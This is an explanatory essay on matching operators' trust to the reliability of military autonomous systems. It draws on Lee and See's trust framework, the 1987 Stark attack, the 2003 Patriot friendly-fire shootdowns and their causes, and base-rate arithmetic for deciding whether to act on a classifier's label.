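# Keeping operators' trust in autonomous systems matched to their reliability, from acquisition to retirement

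## What it means for trust to match reliability

An autonomous system is a machine that selects and carries out some of its actions without a person directing each one, so its operators must decide how far to depend on it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, call an operator's trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do in the conditions at hand. Operators who trust the system more than that (overtrust) miss its errors, while those who trust it less (undertrust) leave a useful system idle. The idea grew out of research on automation in workplaces such as cockpits and control rooms, and the US Defense Department's scientific advisers now regard it as central to whether the armed forces adopt autonomous systems.

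People can trust the same machine too little or too much. The US Navy's Phalanx is a radar-directed Gatling gun that serves as a ship's last defense against incoming missiles. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the crew kept the Phalanx off while on station and moved it to standby only about a minute before the first missile hit. The gun might have stopped both missiles if it had been on automatic and the ship had turned to give it a clear field of fire. An electronic warfare operator had also silenced the audible missile alarm, which he said went off too easily and distracted him from other work. Suppose a second crew leaves its Phalanx on automatic while sailing among friendly ships, confident that it will fire only at enemy missiles. That crew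 trusts the gun too much. GulfLINK's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, a Defense Department account of the 1991 Gulf War, lists one friendly-fire incident that involved a Phalanx.

### Trust, reliance, reliability and trustworthiness

There is little reason in the record to think the Stark's gun was idle because the crew distrusted it. The watch team did not expect an Iraqi aircraft to attack. The Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* reported that the captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters a lookout's sighting left only a few seconds to act, and that the crew was still switching the Phalanx from manual to automatic. Whoever left the gun off may have thought well of it, unlike the operator who silenced the alarm, who plainly thought poorly of the alarm.

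Operators' trust in a system is distinct from their reliance on it. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 research review by the engineers Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help an individual reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is exposed to harm. Reliance is behavior. An operator relies on a system by accepting its output or leaving it in control, rather than overriding it or switching it off. Lee and See link trust to reliance through a chain borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behavior if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. For example, an operator may trust a system and intend to use it, yet have no time to engage it or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

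Some researchers define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, which makes it an intention rather than an attitude. Lee and See object that workload, self-confidence and awareness of the situation also affect what people intend and do, so this definition makes it hard to separate the effect of trust from the effects of those factors. The distinction matters to a military force because better evidence of a system's performance may help if crews leave it off out of distrust, but not if they leave it off because it takes too long to start.

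A system's reliability is how often it does the right thing in stated conditions. The figure applies only to those conditions, since a sensor that identifies 95 of every 100 vessels correctly on the open sea may identify only 60 near a crowded coast. Trustworthiness is broader and covers everything about a system that would justify trusting it. Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance (what the system does and has done), process (whether its way of working suits the situation) and purpose (whether people are using it for what its designers intended). A system can have an excellent record and still deserve little trust on a new task, because the record comes from other tasks. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, also distinguishes a system's actual trustworthiness from its perceived trustworthiness, which is all that operators have access to.

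An operator may also have to rely on a system they distrust. The Stark's Phalanx had reportedly had maintenance problems in the preceding weeks and was overdue for a calibration check, though nothing shows that it was out of order. A captain who knew this would have had reason to doubt the gun, but with a missile seconds away he would still have had to put it on automatic. In manual mode the gun would sound alarms but not fire, an official told the Los Angeles Times (*Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*). The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, expected whole forces to act the same way, adopting autonomous systems they do not trust only in extreme cases, such as missions that nobody can perform otherwise. A researcher who only counted how often crews switched on a system they distrusted but needed would wrongly conclude that they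 trusted it.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe the match between trust and capability by three properties. The most familiar is calibration, "the correspondence between a person's trust in the automation and the automation's capabilities". On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis, perfect calibration is the diagonal. Points above the line represent overtrust, and points below it represent what Lee and See call distrust. Later papers, including *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), usually use the term undertrust.

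Resolution is how finely trust follows changes in capability. Suppose the sensor is right 95 percent of the time at sea and 60 percent of the time near the coast, and the ship divides its days equally between the two. An operator who always expects the sensor to be right about 78 percent of the time is almost exactly correct on average. But the operator trusts it too little at sea, wasting effort on checking, and too much near the coast, where checking matters most. This trust has poor resolution because it stays the same while the sensor's capability varies widely. A survey that asked the operator for one overall rating would not reveal the problem.

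Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular function or time. An operator with high functional specificity trusts particular functions and modes, and might trust a system to track an aircraft but doubt its identification of whose aircraft it is. With low functional specificity, a good tracking record also raises the operator's trust in identification. When temporal specificity is high, trust changes with the system's capability from moment to moment, falling when an enemy jams the radar and recovering when the jamming stops. When it is low, trust reflects only long-run changes in capability. High specificity is difficult for operators because they cannot trust each mode separately unless they have been told, or have learned from experience, how each one performs.

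Taylor, who works on pilots' trust in automated air combat, uses a narrower definition of overtrust and undertrust, taken from Okamura and Yamada, that accounts for the operator's own ability. Let *P*(auto) be the probability that the machine succeeds at a task, *P*(trust) the operator's estimate of that probability, and *P*(man) the probability that the operator succeeds by hand. Overtrust then means *P*(trust) > *P*(man) > *P*(auto), so the operator thinks the machine is more likely to succeed when it is actually less likely to. Undertrust reverses both inequalities. Suppose the machine succeeds 60 percent of the time and the operator 50 percent, but the operator estimates the machine's success rate at 90 percent. Lee and See would call this overtrust, but Taylor's definition would not count it, because handing over the task is still the right choice. The narrower definition identifies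 errors that change a decision today, but it misses the inflated estimate, which will lead the operator to choose wrongly once conditions worsen and the machine's success rate falls to 40 percent. Lee and See's definition is therefore the safer standard for a system that will change over decades of service.

Matching trust to reliability requires that someone can establish when the machine was right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, accept calibration for well-defined problems, where the possible states and outcomes are known, but object to extending it to problems where the goals are unsettled. An accurate recommendation can still lead to a bad decision if it answers the wrong question. Their objection has some force for military systems. Investigators can usually determine afterwards whether a radar track was a missile, but no reliability figure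 can settle whether a frigate should have fired on the aircraft of a country that was, in 1987, almost an ally. Calibrated trust is a good standard for a machine that detects, tracks and classifies, but it is inadequate for one that advises on whether to fight.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Lee and See built on earlier terms for how people use automation. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four categories, including use, misuse and disuse. Use means that operators voluntarily turn automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. On the cruise ship Royal Majesty, for example, the automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, as when some paper mill operators rejected automated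 controllers and the mills lost part of the benefit.

Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which can far outnumber true ones even when a detector is accurate. Suppose an alarm catches 99 percent of real attacks and sounds wrongly on 1 percent of the occasions when there is none. If one occasion in 10,000 is an attack, then 10,000 occasions produce about one true alarm and 100 false ones. The device is right 99 percent of the time, yet about 99 percent of its alarms are false. An operator might understandably silence it, but the ship would then have no warning of the real attack. Preventing this is largely up to the designers, who choose how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing an attack, and who go wrong when they set that trade-off without considering how rare attacks are.

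The fourth category, abuse, occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for its effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. A commander who halves a watch team because new software classifies contacts, and leaves one sailor with three screens, has abused automation in this sense even if the software works. Abuse can later lead to both misuse and disuse. It is the most important category for an account that runs from acquisition to retirement, because it means some causes of bad reliance arise years before any operator uses the system.

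### The operator as supervisor

Operators of autonomous systems mostly work under supervisory control, in which the machine acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. Sheridan, in *Automation*, divides the supervisor's work into planning the operation, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. On a warship, the planning and programming may happen hours or months before an attack, and people other than the watch team may do them. The watch team monitors the machine and has only the seconds that remain to diagnose problems and intervene. Military writers distinguish a person in the loop, who must approve an action before the machine takes it, from a person on the loop, who watches and can stop it.

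Robert Sumwalt of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, said at a roundtable recorded in the Volpe Center's *Automation and the Human* that "Humans are not good monitors of highly automated systems". A supervisor who only watches is less engaged than one who steers, and has to catch up with the situation before intervening.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence against it. It overlaps with overtrust, but overtrust is an attitude, which an operator can hold for months without consequence if the machine happens to be right. Automation bias appears in a decision, when the operator follows the machine even though another display or a lookout contradicts it. Someone short of time may do this even without a high opinion of the system, because checking is slow.

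### The life of a military system and its feedback loops

Supervisors form their trust in a military system late in a long process. The process starts with a requirement, a statement of what the force needs the system to do. Engineers design and build the system, testers try it, and the force then fields it, issuing it to units with the training and support to use it. Updates to its software and parts follow for years, until the force retires it.

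Several kinds of document and test govern how people come to rely on it along the way:

- Doctrine is a force's official guidance on how it fights and uses its equipment.
- A concept of operations describes how a particular system will be used, by whom, where and for what. It might specify a three-person crew defending an airfield against ballistic missiles, in airspace shared with friendly aircraft.
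- Tactics, techniques and procedures are the detailed working methods that units follow, down to which mode to select and who has to confirm a target.
- Developmental testing asks whether the system meets its specification.
- Operational testing asks whether typical users can do their mission with it in realistic conditions. A system can pass the developmental tests and fail here, because its displays confuse a tired crew.

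The people involved at each stage need different evidence. Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, point out that certifiers have to argue that the software will always behave as intended, which makes its learning and adaptive parts the hardest for them to trust. A certificate does not meet an operator's narrower need to know whether to rely on the system in the situation at hand.

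Traditional programs go through the stages roughly in sequence. The Defense Science Board argued in 2016 that an autonomous system instead needs a continuous loop, from experiments, doctrine and concepts of operation through requirements, design, testing, training and operations, then back to the start. The Board reasoned that such systems depend heavily on software that changes, and that some learn in use, so the tests they once passed no longer cover everything they do. In a feedback loop, as the term is used here, what people learn in one activity changes another, and what they learn there changes the first. The table divides the Board's loop into smaller ones that affect operators' trust.

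| Loop | Information out | Information back |
|---|---|---|
| Concept of operations and design | Who will operate the system, where, and with how much time to intervene | What the machine can and cannot do, and which decisions it leaves to the crew |
| Design and testing | Intended limits, known weak modes, assumptions about the environment | Failures found, and the conditions that produced them |
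| Testing and doctrine | Reliability for each function in each tested condition | The situations in which commanders want to allow automatic action, for testers to try |
| Testing and training | What the system's errors look like on the screen, and how often to expect them | Which errors trainees miss, and which correct outputs they reject |
| Training and tactics | Whether crews can carry out the procedures in the time available | Revised procedures to practice |
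| Operations and testing | Conditions outside the tested range, overrides, near misses | Fresh reliability figures for those conditions |
| Updates and training | What changed, and which earlier experience no longer applies | Habits from the old version that persist in the new one |
| Operations and acquisition | Faults and workarounds that need money to fix | Which fixes are coming, when, and what to do until then |
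| Retirement and the next requirement | The old system's record of failures, misuse and disuse | Questions to put to its last crews before they disperse |

Several of these loops have had advocates for years. In 2012 the Defense Science Board wanted operational experience to guide research and testers to develop training techniques that build trust. In 2024 the Board called for testing that leads into training and operations without a break. CNA (2017), a research organization that works for the US military, identified a disconnect between the design of autonomous systems and the development of concepts of operation. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) says that when machines share perception and choice with people, the system's design has to include how the human and machine will work together. This calls for more experimentation during development than a traditional program allows.

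The loop between testing and training carries the information operators most directly need, and it failed before the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. A single reliability score for the whole system would help calibration a little but would not improve resolution or specificity. Crews need reliability figures broken down by function and condition, along with a plain statement of the conditions nobody has tested.

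## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: test findings that never reached the crews

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defense system. Its radar tracks objects, its computer classifies them as aircraft or as one of several kinds of missile, and its launchers fire interceptors at the hostile ones. US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, but in the other two they shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Operational tests had already shown that the computer sometimes misclassified objects, but nobody had built that finding into the crews' training or procedures.

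The fullest public explanation of the shootdowns comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traces the causes through two decades of testing and of MANPRINT, the Army's program for fitting equipment to the soldiers who use it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) adds the system's early history and Hawley's own part in it.

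### An automatic mode inherited from nuclear defense

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the computer helps the operator conduct an engagement but cannot fire until the operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley describes the semi-automatic mode as a modest step beyond Hawk, an older air defense missile, and the automatic mode as a large jump. An engineer at the prime contractor told him the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, the first operational US defense against ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s.

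The Safeguard missile defense system was built to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Once its crew gave permission, the computer largely ran the battle. That design was reasonable because almost any risk was acceptable in such a war and no friendly aircraft flew at that height. Patriot works much lower, in crowded airspace where tracks are harder to classify. Yet its automatic mode was also close to all-or-nothing, and operators had few chances to influence an engagement other than by stopping it.

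Some in the Army wanted automatic to be Patriot's normal mode. Studies that Hawley worked on during development suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because its algorithms could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, its guidance to units was not to use automatic mode. The mode stayed in the system because it already existed and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

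This changed after upgrades that began in 1988 gave Patriot a limited ability to engage short-range ballistic missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. They had little alternative, since such an engagement is too fast and too complex for a person to control step by step. In Hawley's view, the Army then made the mistake of taking the apparent success as grounds for relying on automatic mode in general, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Patriot's culture came to emphasize "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

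The success was also smaller than it first appeared. According to Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003), the Army initially claimed 45 intercepts of 47 Scuds, then cut its estimate within a year to 79 percent over Saudi Arabia and 40 percent over Israel. Slate also reports that the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, credited Patriot with only 9 percent. Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* states this finding more carefully, saying the office judged that the strongest evidence supported about 9 percent of the reported intercepts. The others were unproven, which does not mean that they missed.

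Even if the 95 percent figure had been accurate, it would have been a poor reason to trust Patriot near friendly aircraft, because the 1991 record mostly shows how well the system hit Scuds, not how well it could tell a Scud from a jet. In Lee and See's terms, the Army's trust had low functional specificity. In 1992 Hawley warned system and training developers about the course they were on and wrote a paper to support his argument, but he did not persuade them. The Army later reduced both the experience of its Patriot crews and the training it gave them.

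### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the RAF board of inquiry, the computer identified missiles partly by their flight profile, and the descending Tornado met its criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria covered the many types available worldwide instead of the ones Iraq was known to have.

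The crew then checked the track with IFF (identification friend or foe), in which a ground station sends a signal and a friendly aircraft replies automatically, but they received no reply. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. All coalition aircraft also used unencrypted IFF, but the battery, Patriot's basic firing unit, had not loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighboring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The crew fired in self-defense, as their rules of engagement allowed, killing both men in the Tornado.

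Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado's crew, because the RAF board judged that the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The board found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, but Hawley puts the time at less than 10 seconds. The figures may measure different intervals, but they suggest different remedies, because a trained crew can check a doubtful track in a minute and can do very little in 10 seconds. FlightGlobal reports that the operators were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks, and belonged to a unit that had successfully engaged a real missile the day before. The board considered the crew fully trained, but on generic threats and not on recognizing false alarms.

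According to the Ministry, a person decided to fire. Human approval did not prevent the error, because the crew had learned to treat the computer's classification as correct and had almost no other information.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any engagement. They had batteries put their launchers in standby while the computers stayed in automatic mode. Nothing could fire until a launcher returned to ready, so that change of status became, in effect, the command to fire.

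On 2 April two F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, on their way back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the sequence from a summary by US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery mistook Lieutenant Nathan White's jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command center, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The matching reports made all three crews "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. But radars and computers of the same design are likely to make the same mistake in the same conditions, so the agreement justified less confidence than independent reports would have.

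The tactical director at the command center then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare the launchers, and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The Washington Post instead describes an order to launch two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes Central Command as saying that the center "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", which fits Hawley's version better.

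Accounts also differ on what the computer got wrong. According to Central Command's summary, the crews mistook the jet itself for a missile. Hawley believes that electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track where there was nothing, and that the interceptor, which carries its own seeker, found White's aircraft nearby. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reports that the battalion's data recorders were not working, so the question may never be settled.

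Riggs, a television reporter, had been embedded with that battalion in Kuwait before the invasion and repeatedly saw false missile tracks on its screens. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran into the operations center shouting at the crew not to shoot, and soldiers said they had almost shot down a Navy F-18. An officer sent daily reports of the problem up the chain of command. Raytheon's trainer could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practice on them. An internal Army report, later leaked, said that a battery in Jordan had experienced false tracks before the war and that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

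Riggs had left the battery before it shot down the aircraft, and his account of that night relies on unnamed sources. They told him that operators could have opened a display showing whether the track was moving at missile or aircraft speed, but that the interceptors launched before anyone did. About 100 miles to the south, another crew's display also began showing the second F/A-18 as a missile. That crew had more time, examined the flight data despite orders to launch, and held fire. The next day, the battery that had killed White had 15 missile symbols on its display at once while out of contact with the command center. Its officers had authority to shoot, but they no longer trusted the system and did nothing. They were probably right that time, since the sources believed the symbols were friendly aircraft, but a crew that ignores every symbol would also ignore a real missile.

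The crews had good reason to trust Patriot against real missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), whose task force reviewed the system's performance in the war, counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable one. Telling aircraft from missiles was harder. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile that Patriot engaged. If the computer mistook even one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would show about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of those missile symbols would be wrong. The true proportion was probably much higher. Riggs reports hundreds of false tracks, while the figures Central Command gave Boese add up to 15 Iraqi ballistic missiles, including six that Patriot units let pass.

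### How the Army Research Laboratory explained it

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, sent an email asking how to keep crews vigilant when the job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He already had the boards' findings on the two incidents, but he wanted to know how the air defense branch had reached the point where the incidents were almost inevitable. Hawley's team at the laboratory read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train, then answered with a causal model.

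The model starts with what Hawley calls undisciplined automation, which Parasuraman and Riley call abuse. Patriot's designers automated what they could and left the rest to the operators. They paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could perform them, how to train for them, or how reliable the computer and crew would be together.

A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot's automatic engagement logic could misclassify tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix this, and developers kept looking for better technology, including more artificial intelligence. Meanwhile, the finding did not reach operator training, battle command practices, or tactics, techniques and procedures. Hawley allows that someone may have told the users, but if so, they did little about it. The Army also assumed that operators would compensate for the computer's known errors, and never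 tested whether they could. Joint exercises gave reason to doubt that they could. According to Boese, Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in an evaluation in March 2000, and made simulated engagements of friendly forces again in April 2002.

Two Army practices made matters worse. Training consisted largely of rote drills, so crews who performed the drills well believed they were ready for combat. Personnel policy tended to put inexperienced soldiers in the key positions at the battery and the battalion. Finally, crews trained to trust the computer showed automation bias, following it when they should have checked it.

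Set against the feedback loops described earlier, the record shows failures in at least seven of them.

| Loop | What people knew or could have learned | What failed to change |
|---|---|---|
| Concept of operations and design | Patriot would work among friendly aircraft, unlike Safeguard | The automatic mode still gave operators few ways to intervene |
| Testing and design | The computer misclassified some tracks | Upgrades fixed the problem only in part |
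| Testing and doctrine | Patriot had targeted friendly aircraft in exercises | Firing doctrine still called for early engagement and trust in the system |
| Testing and training | Which kinds of track the computer confused | Crews drilled routines and did not practice spotting false alarms |
| Operations and training | Close calls in 1991, false tracks in Jordan before the invasion | Crews in Kuwait met the false tracks without warning |
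| Updates and training | Each upgrade moved operators further from manual control toward supervision | Training and human factors assessments still treated Patriot as a manual system |
| Operations and acquisition | IFF had performed poorly in many exercises | No lasting fix arrived before the war |

Hawley found one reason for these failures when he helped evaluate a later software version. When Army testers find a fault in equipment, the program manager has to submit a plan to correct it, and an independent evaluator monitors progress. No equivalent process exists for problems with training, doctrine or procedures. The evaluator judged that it could tell the commands that run the Army's schools and units about a problem, but could not require them to acknowledge it or plan a remedy. Testers had therefore often labeled a human performance problem a training issue that someone could fix later,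 but usually nobody did.

### Individual error and systemic causes

An Army board of inquiry recommended a general officer's reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case. It found that the evidence available at the time justified destroying the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, because the crews in both incidents did what their training and commanders had taught them. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted. In the Tornado case, it found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

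The board had some reason to fault the tactical director. If Riggs's sources are right, another crew in the same battalion, with the same training, checked the flight data that night and refused to fire. But that crew was farther from the apparent missile and had more time. The director had seconds, two batteries reporting the same threat, and an arrangement of launchers and modes in which a preparatory order fired a missile. A reprimand would have left that arrangement in place for the next director. Hawley's explanation also accounts for the Tornado shootdown ten days earlier, when a different crew trusted the same kind of classification. Besides faulting the director, the board criticized rote drills and called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

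Still, Hawley's model rests on two incidents in one war, and so many things went wrong at once that nobody can say how much each contributed. The RAF board concluded that a working IFF reply would have saved the Tornado, however much the crew trusted their computer. Patriot units with the same culture also let nearly all of the 41,000 sorties pass safely, so that culture made such errors possible but not common. The team knew the outcome when it built the model, and Hawley had an interest in vindicating his old warning. In his favor, the warning dates from 1992, and he claims only that his field can predict the kinds of error that will occur, not when or how many. Similar problems have appeared elsewhere. Seck (2025) reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that an inquiry into the Navy's 2024 shootdown of its own jet also found rushed training and failed equipment. The Patriot case is good evidence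 that a known fault can reach combat because the people who must compensate for it never hear of it, but it cannot show how often that happens or how many shootdowns better training alone would have prevented.

### Remedies, and a test that repeated the problem

The first response was an overcorrection. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission, so this effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that needed intercepting. Similar restrictions still applied in 2017.

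The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls: the encrypted IFF, the lack of a shared air picture among US systems, and a largely automatic operating philosophy that suited the conditions poorly. It recommended fixing the IFF, adding protections such as safe return corridors, and giving operators more oversight and control. In an unclassified extract of its full report, quoted by Hawley, the Board also called for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". The Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require an automatic design. Hawley agrees, and warns that operators who supervise too closely in a mass attack could be overwhelmed. Crews therefore need to know when each mode is suitable, because a general rule in favor of manual control would only replace overtrust with undertrust.

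The Army changed the equipment in several ways. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists satellite radios for battalion command centers and software that classified and correlated tracks better. In the Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley describes a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. It gives commanders the control they had sought by putting launchers in standby, without letting a change in launcher status trigger an engagement.

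In 2006 and 2007, the Army ran an operational test of Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), which contained many of the software fixes. It also tried a new battalion-level coordination center, modeled loosely on the combat information center of the Navy's Aegis cruisers, to take engagement decisions away from two people in a van. Hawley's team watched the test unit prepare from the fall of 2005 and saw soldiers complete training events without reaching the required performance. During the test, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections, were still far too frequent.

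The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) reported in *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program* that PDB-6 worked much better with other air defense systems than Patriot had in 2002. But the new software increased some operators' workload, and parts of it required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. The Army had only one simulator of the necessary type, so it could test only one battery at a time. It therefore could not realistically test the situation that killed White, in which two batteries and a command center reinforced one another's mistake. The Army later acquired a second simulator.

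Hawley draws four lessons from Patriot's history. One is that a flawed initial concept may be impossible to correct after development begins. Patriot's developers wrongly assumed that automation would remove many human performance problems and reduce the need for training. Another is that training has to change as a system becomes more complex. Operators who supervise a computer need to understand how it reaches its conclusions, and repeating the same drill will not teach them that.

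He also wants more rigorous testing of soldiers and equipment together. The Army classed soldier performance as a supportability issue, like maintenance, and testers relied on questionnaires to assess it. Operators new to a system cannot report problems they do not know enough to notice. If they are also poorly trained, a bad result may reflect the system, the crew or both, and no later analysis can separate the two causes. Testers of PDB-6 often rewrote events to suit what the crews could do. This kept the test moving but hid the weakness it should have measured.

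Hawley's last lesson is that a lesson is not learned until something changes. His team came under heavy pressure to support the release of PDB-6 on the promise of later fixes. The formal request for release mostly ignored the human performance problems, although they resembled those an Army board had linked to the 2003 shootdowns.

Later reform efforts had mixed results. In a successful demonstration, the laboratory and the Air Defense School had expert instructors train soldiers from an operational Patriot unit through deliberate practice, meaning repeated work on difficult cases with feedback. Units could afterwards obtain the extra training equipment, but Hawley wrote in the Armed Forces Journal that the Army had done little to adopt the teaching method, which he thought more important. The Army also kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they became experts. By 2017 it had at least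 accepted that Patriot could be wrong, and instructors were teaching crews to question its classifications, though courses were not much longer.

DOT&E continued to find the same gap in operational tests. After testing of the next software version, PDB-6.5, it concluded that Patriot's complexity "has exceeded the current operator capabilities and training". In fiscal 2017, during testing of PDB-8, DOT&E reported that training was inadequate for complex engagements, as it had been in the three previous rounds. The new software was still intended partly to reduce false tracks. DOT&E also had a recommendation still open from fiscal 2005 that the Army test Patriot in joint exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, the conditions in which the 2003 shootdowns occurred.

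## When reliance is justified and how the match is measured

In 2003, Patriot crews had to decide whether to fire based on a symbol on a screen. The right choice depended on how likely the symbol was to be correct and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, combines these two factors in a short rule. The rule implies what a crew needs to know about its machine and what testers must measure to judge whether the crew's trust matches the machine's reliability.

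### The threshold for acting on a label

Suppose the computer labels a track hostile. Let p be the probability that the track really is hostile, given that label. Let C_f be the cost of hitting a friend and C_m the cost of missing a threat, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. A crew that fires pays C_f whenever the track is a friend, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_f. A crew that holds fire pays C_m whenever the track is a threat, so its expected cost is p × C_m. Firing is the cheaper choice when

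p × C_m > (1 − p) × C_f

and solving for p gives

p > C_f / (C_f + C_m).

The fraction on the right is the threshold. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, and the crew should fire when the label is more likely right than wrong. If hitting a friend is nine times as bad as missing a threat, it rises to 90 percent. If missing the threat is four times as bad, because the missile is heading for a crowded base, it falls to 20 percent. The crew should then fire at some tracks that are probably friendly, a policy few commanders would put in writing.

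A crew with time to spare does better to check the track first. If the check always reveals the truth and adds an expected loss of k, it is better than firing when k is less than (1 − p) × C_f and better than holding fire when k is less than p × C_m. In air defense, k comes mostly from the risk that a missile arrives while the crew is still checking. The less time the crew that shot down the Tornado really had, the larger k was and the weaker the case for checking.

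### Why a single accuracy figure misleads a crew

The threshold applies to the chance that a track is hostile given its label, but manufacturers and testers usually report how often the classifier labels tracks correctly. These figures can differ greatly, as they did for the ship's alarm described earlier.

Suppose 1,000 tracks cross a battery's screen and 10 of them are hostile. The classifier correctly labels 99 percent of hostile tracks and 99 percent of friendly ones. On average, it labels 9.9 of the 10 hostile tracks correctly and mislabels 9.9 of the 990 friendly tracks as hostile. About half of its hostile labels are therefore wrong, while roughly one in 10,000 of its friendly labels is wrong.

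A crew that knows only that the classifier is 99 percent accurate will naturally expect one hostile label in 100 to be wrong. If the crew requires 90 percent confidence to fire, it will fire on every hostile label, even though each has only a 50 percent chance of being right and the crew should hold fire or check. The figure is true and the crew reasons soundly from it, but it measures accuracy across all labels, and the decision to fire depends on the accuracy of hostile labels alone. The same figure also leads the crew to trust friendly labels slightly too little, so it produces both overtrust and undertrust in the same machine.

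The gap depends on how common hostile tracks are, known as the base rate. With the same classifier, the results are as follows.

| Hostile tracks per 1,000 | Correct hostile labels | False hostile labels | Chance that a hostile label is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 9.99 | 9% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 100 | 99 | 9 | 92% |
| 500 | 495 | 5 | 99% |

The headline figure matches what the crew needs only in the last row. Half of all tracks might well be hostile on a test range, where every sortie costs money and testers want to see the system engage. In a war like the one in 2003, friendly sorties outnumber enemy missiles by thousands to one. A crew that learned to trust the system on the range would bring that trust to a war where a "hostile" label is much less likely to be correct.

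Overall accuracy can also hide a complete failure to detect attacks. If 10 of 1,000 tracks are hostile, a classifier that labels every track friendly is right 99 percent of the time but misses every hostile track. Crews need at least separate rates for hostile tracks labeled friendly and friendly tracks labeled hostile, along with an estimate of the share of tracks that are currently hostile.

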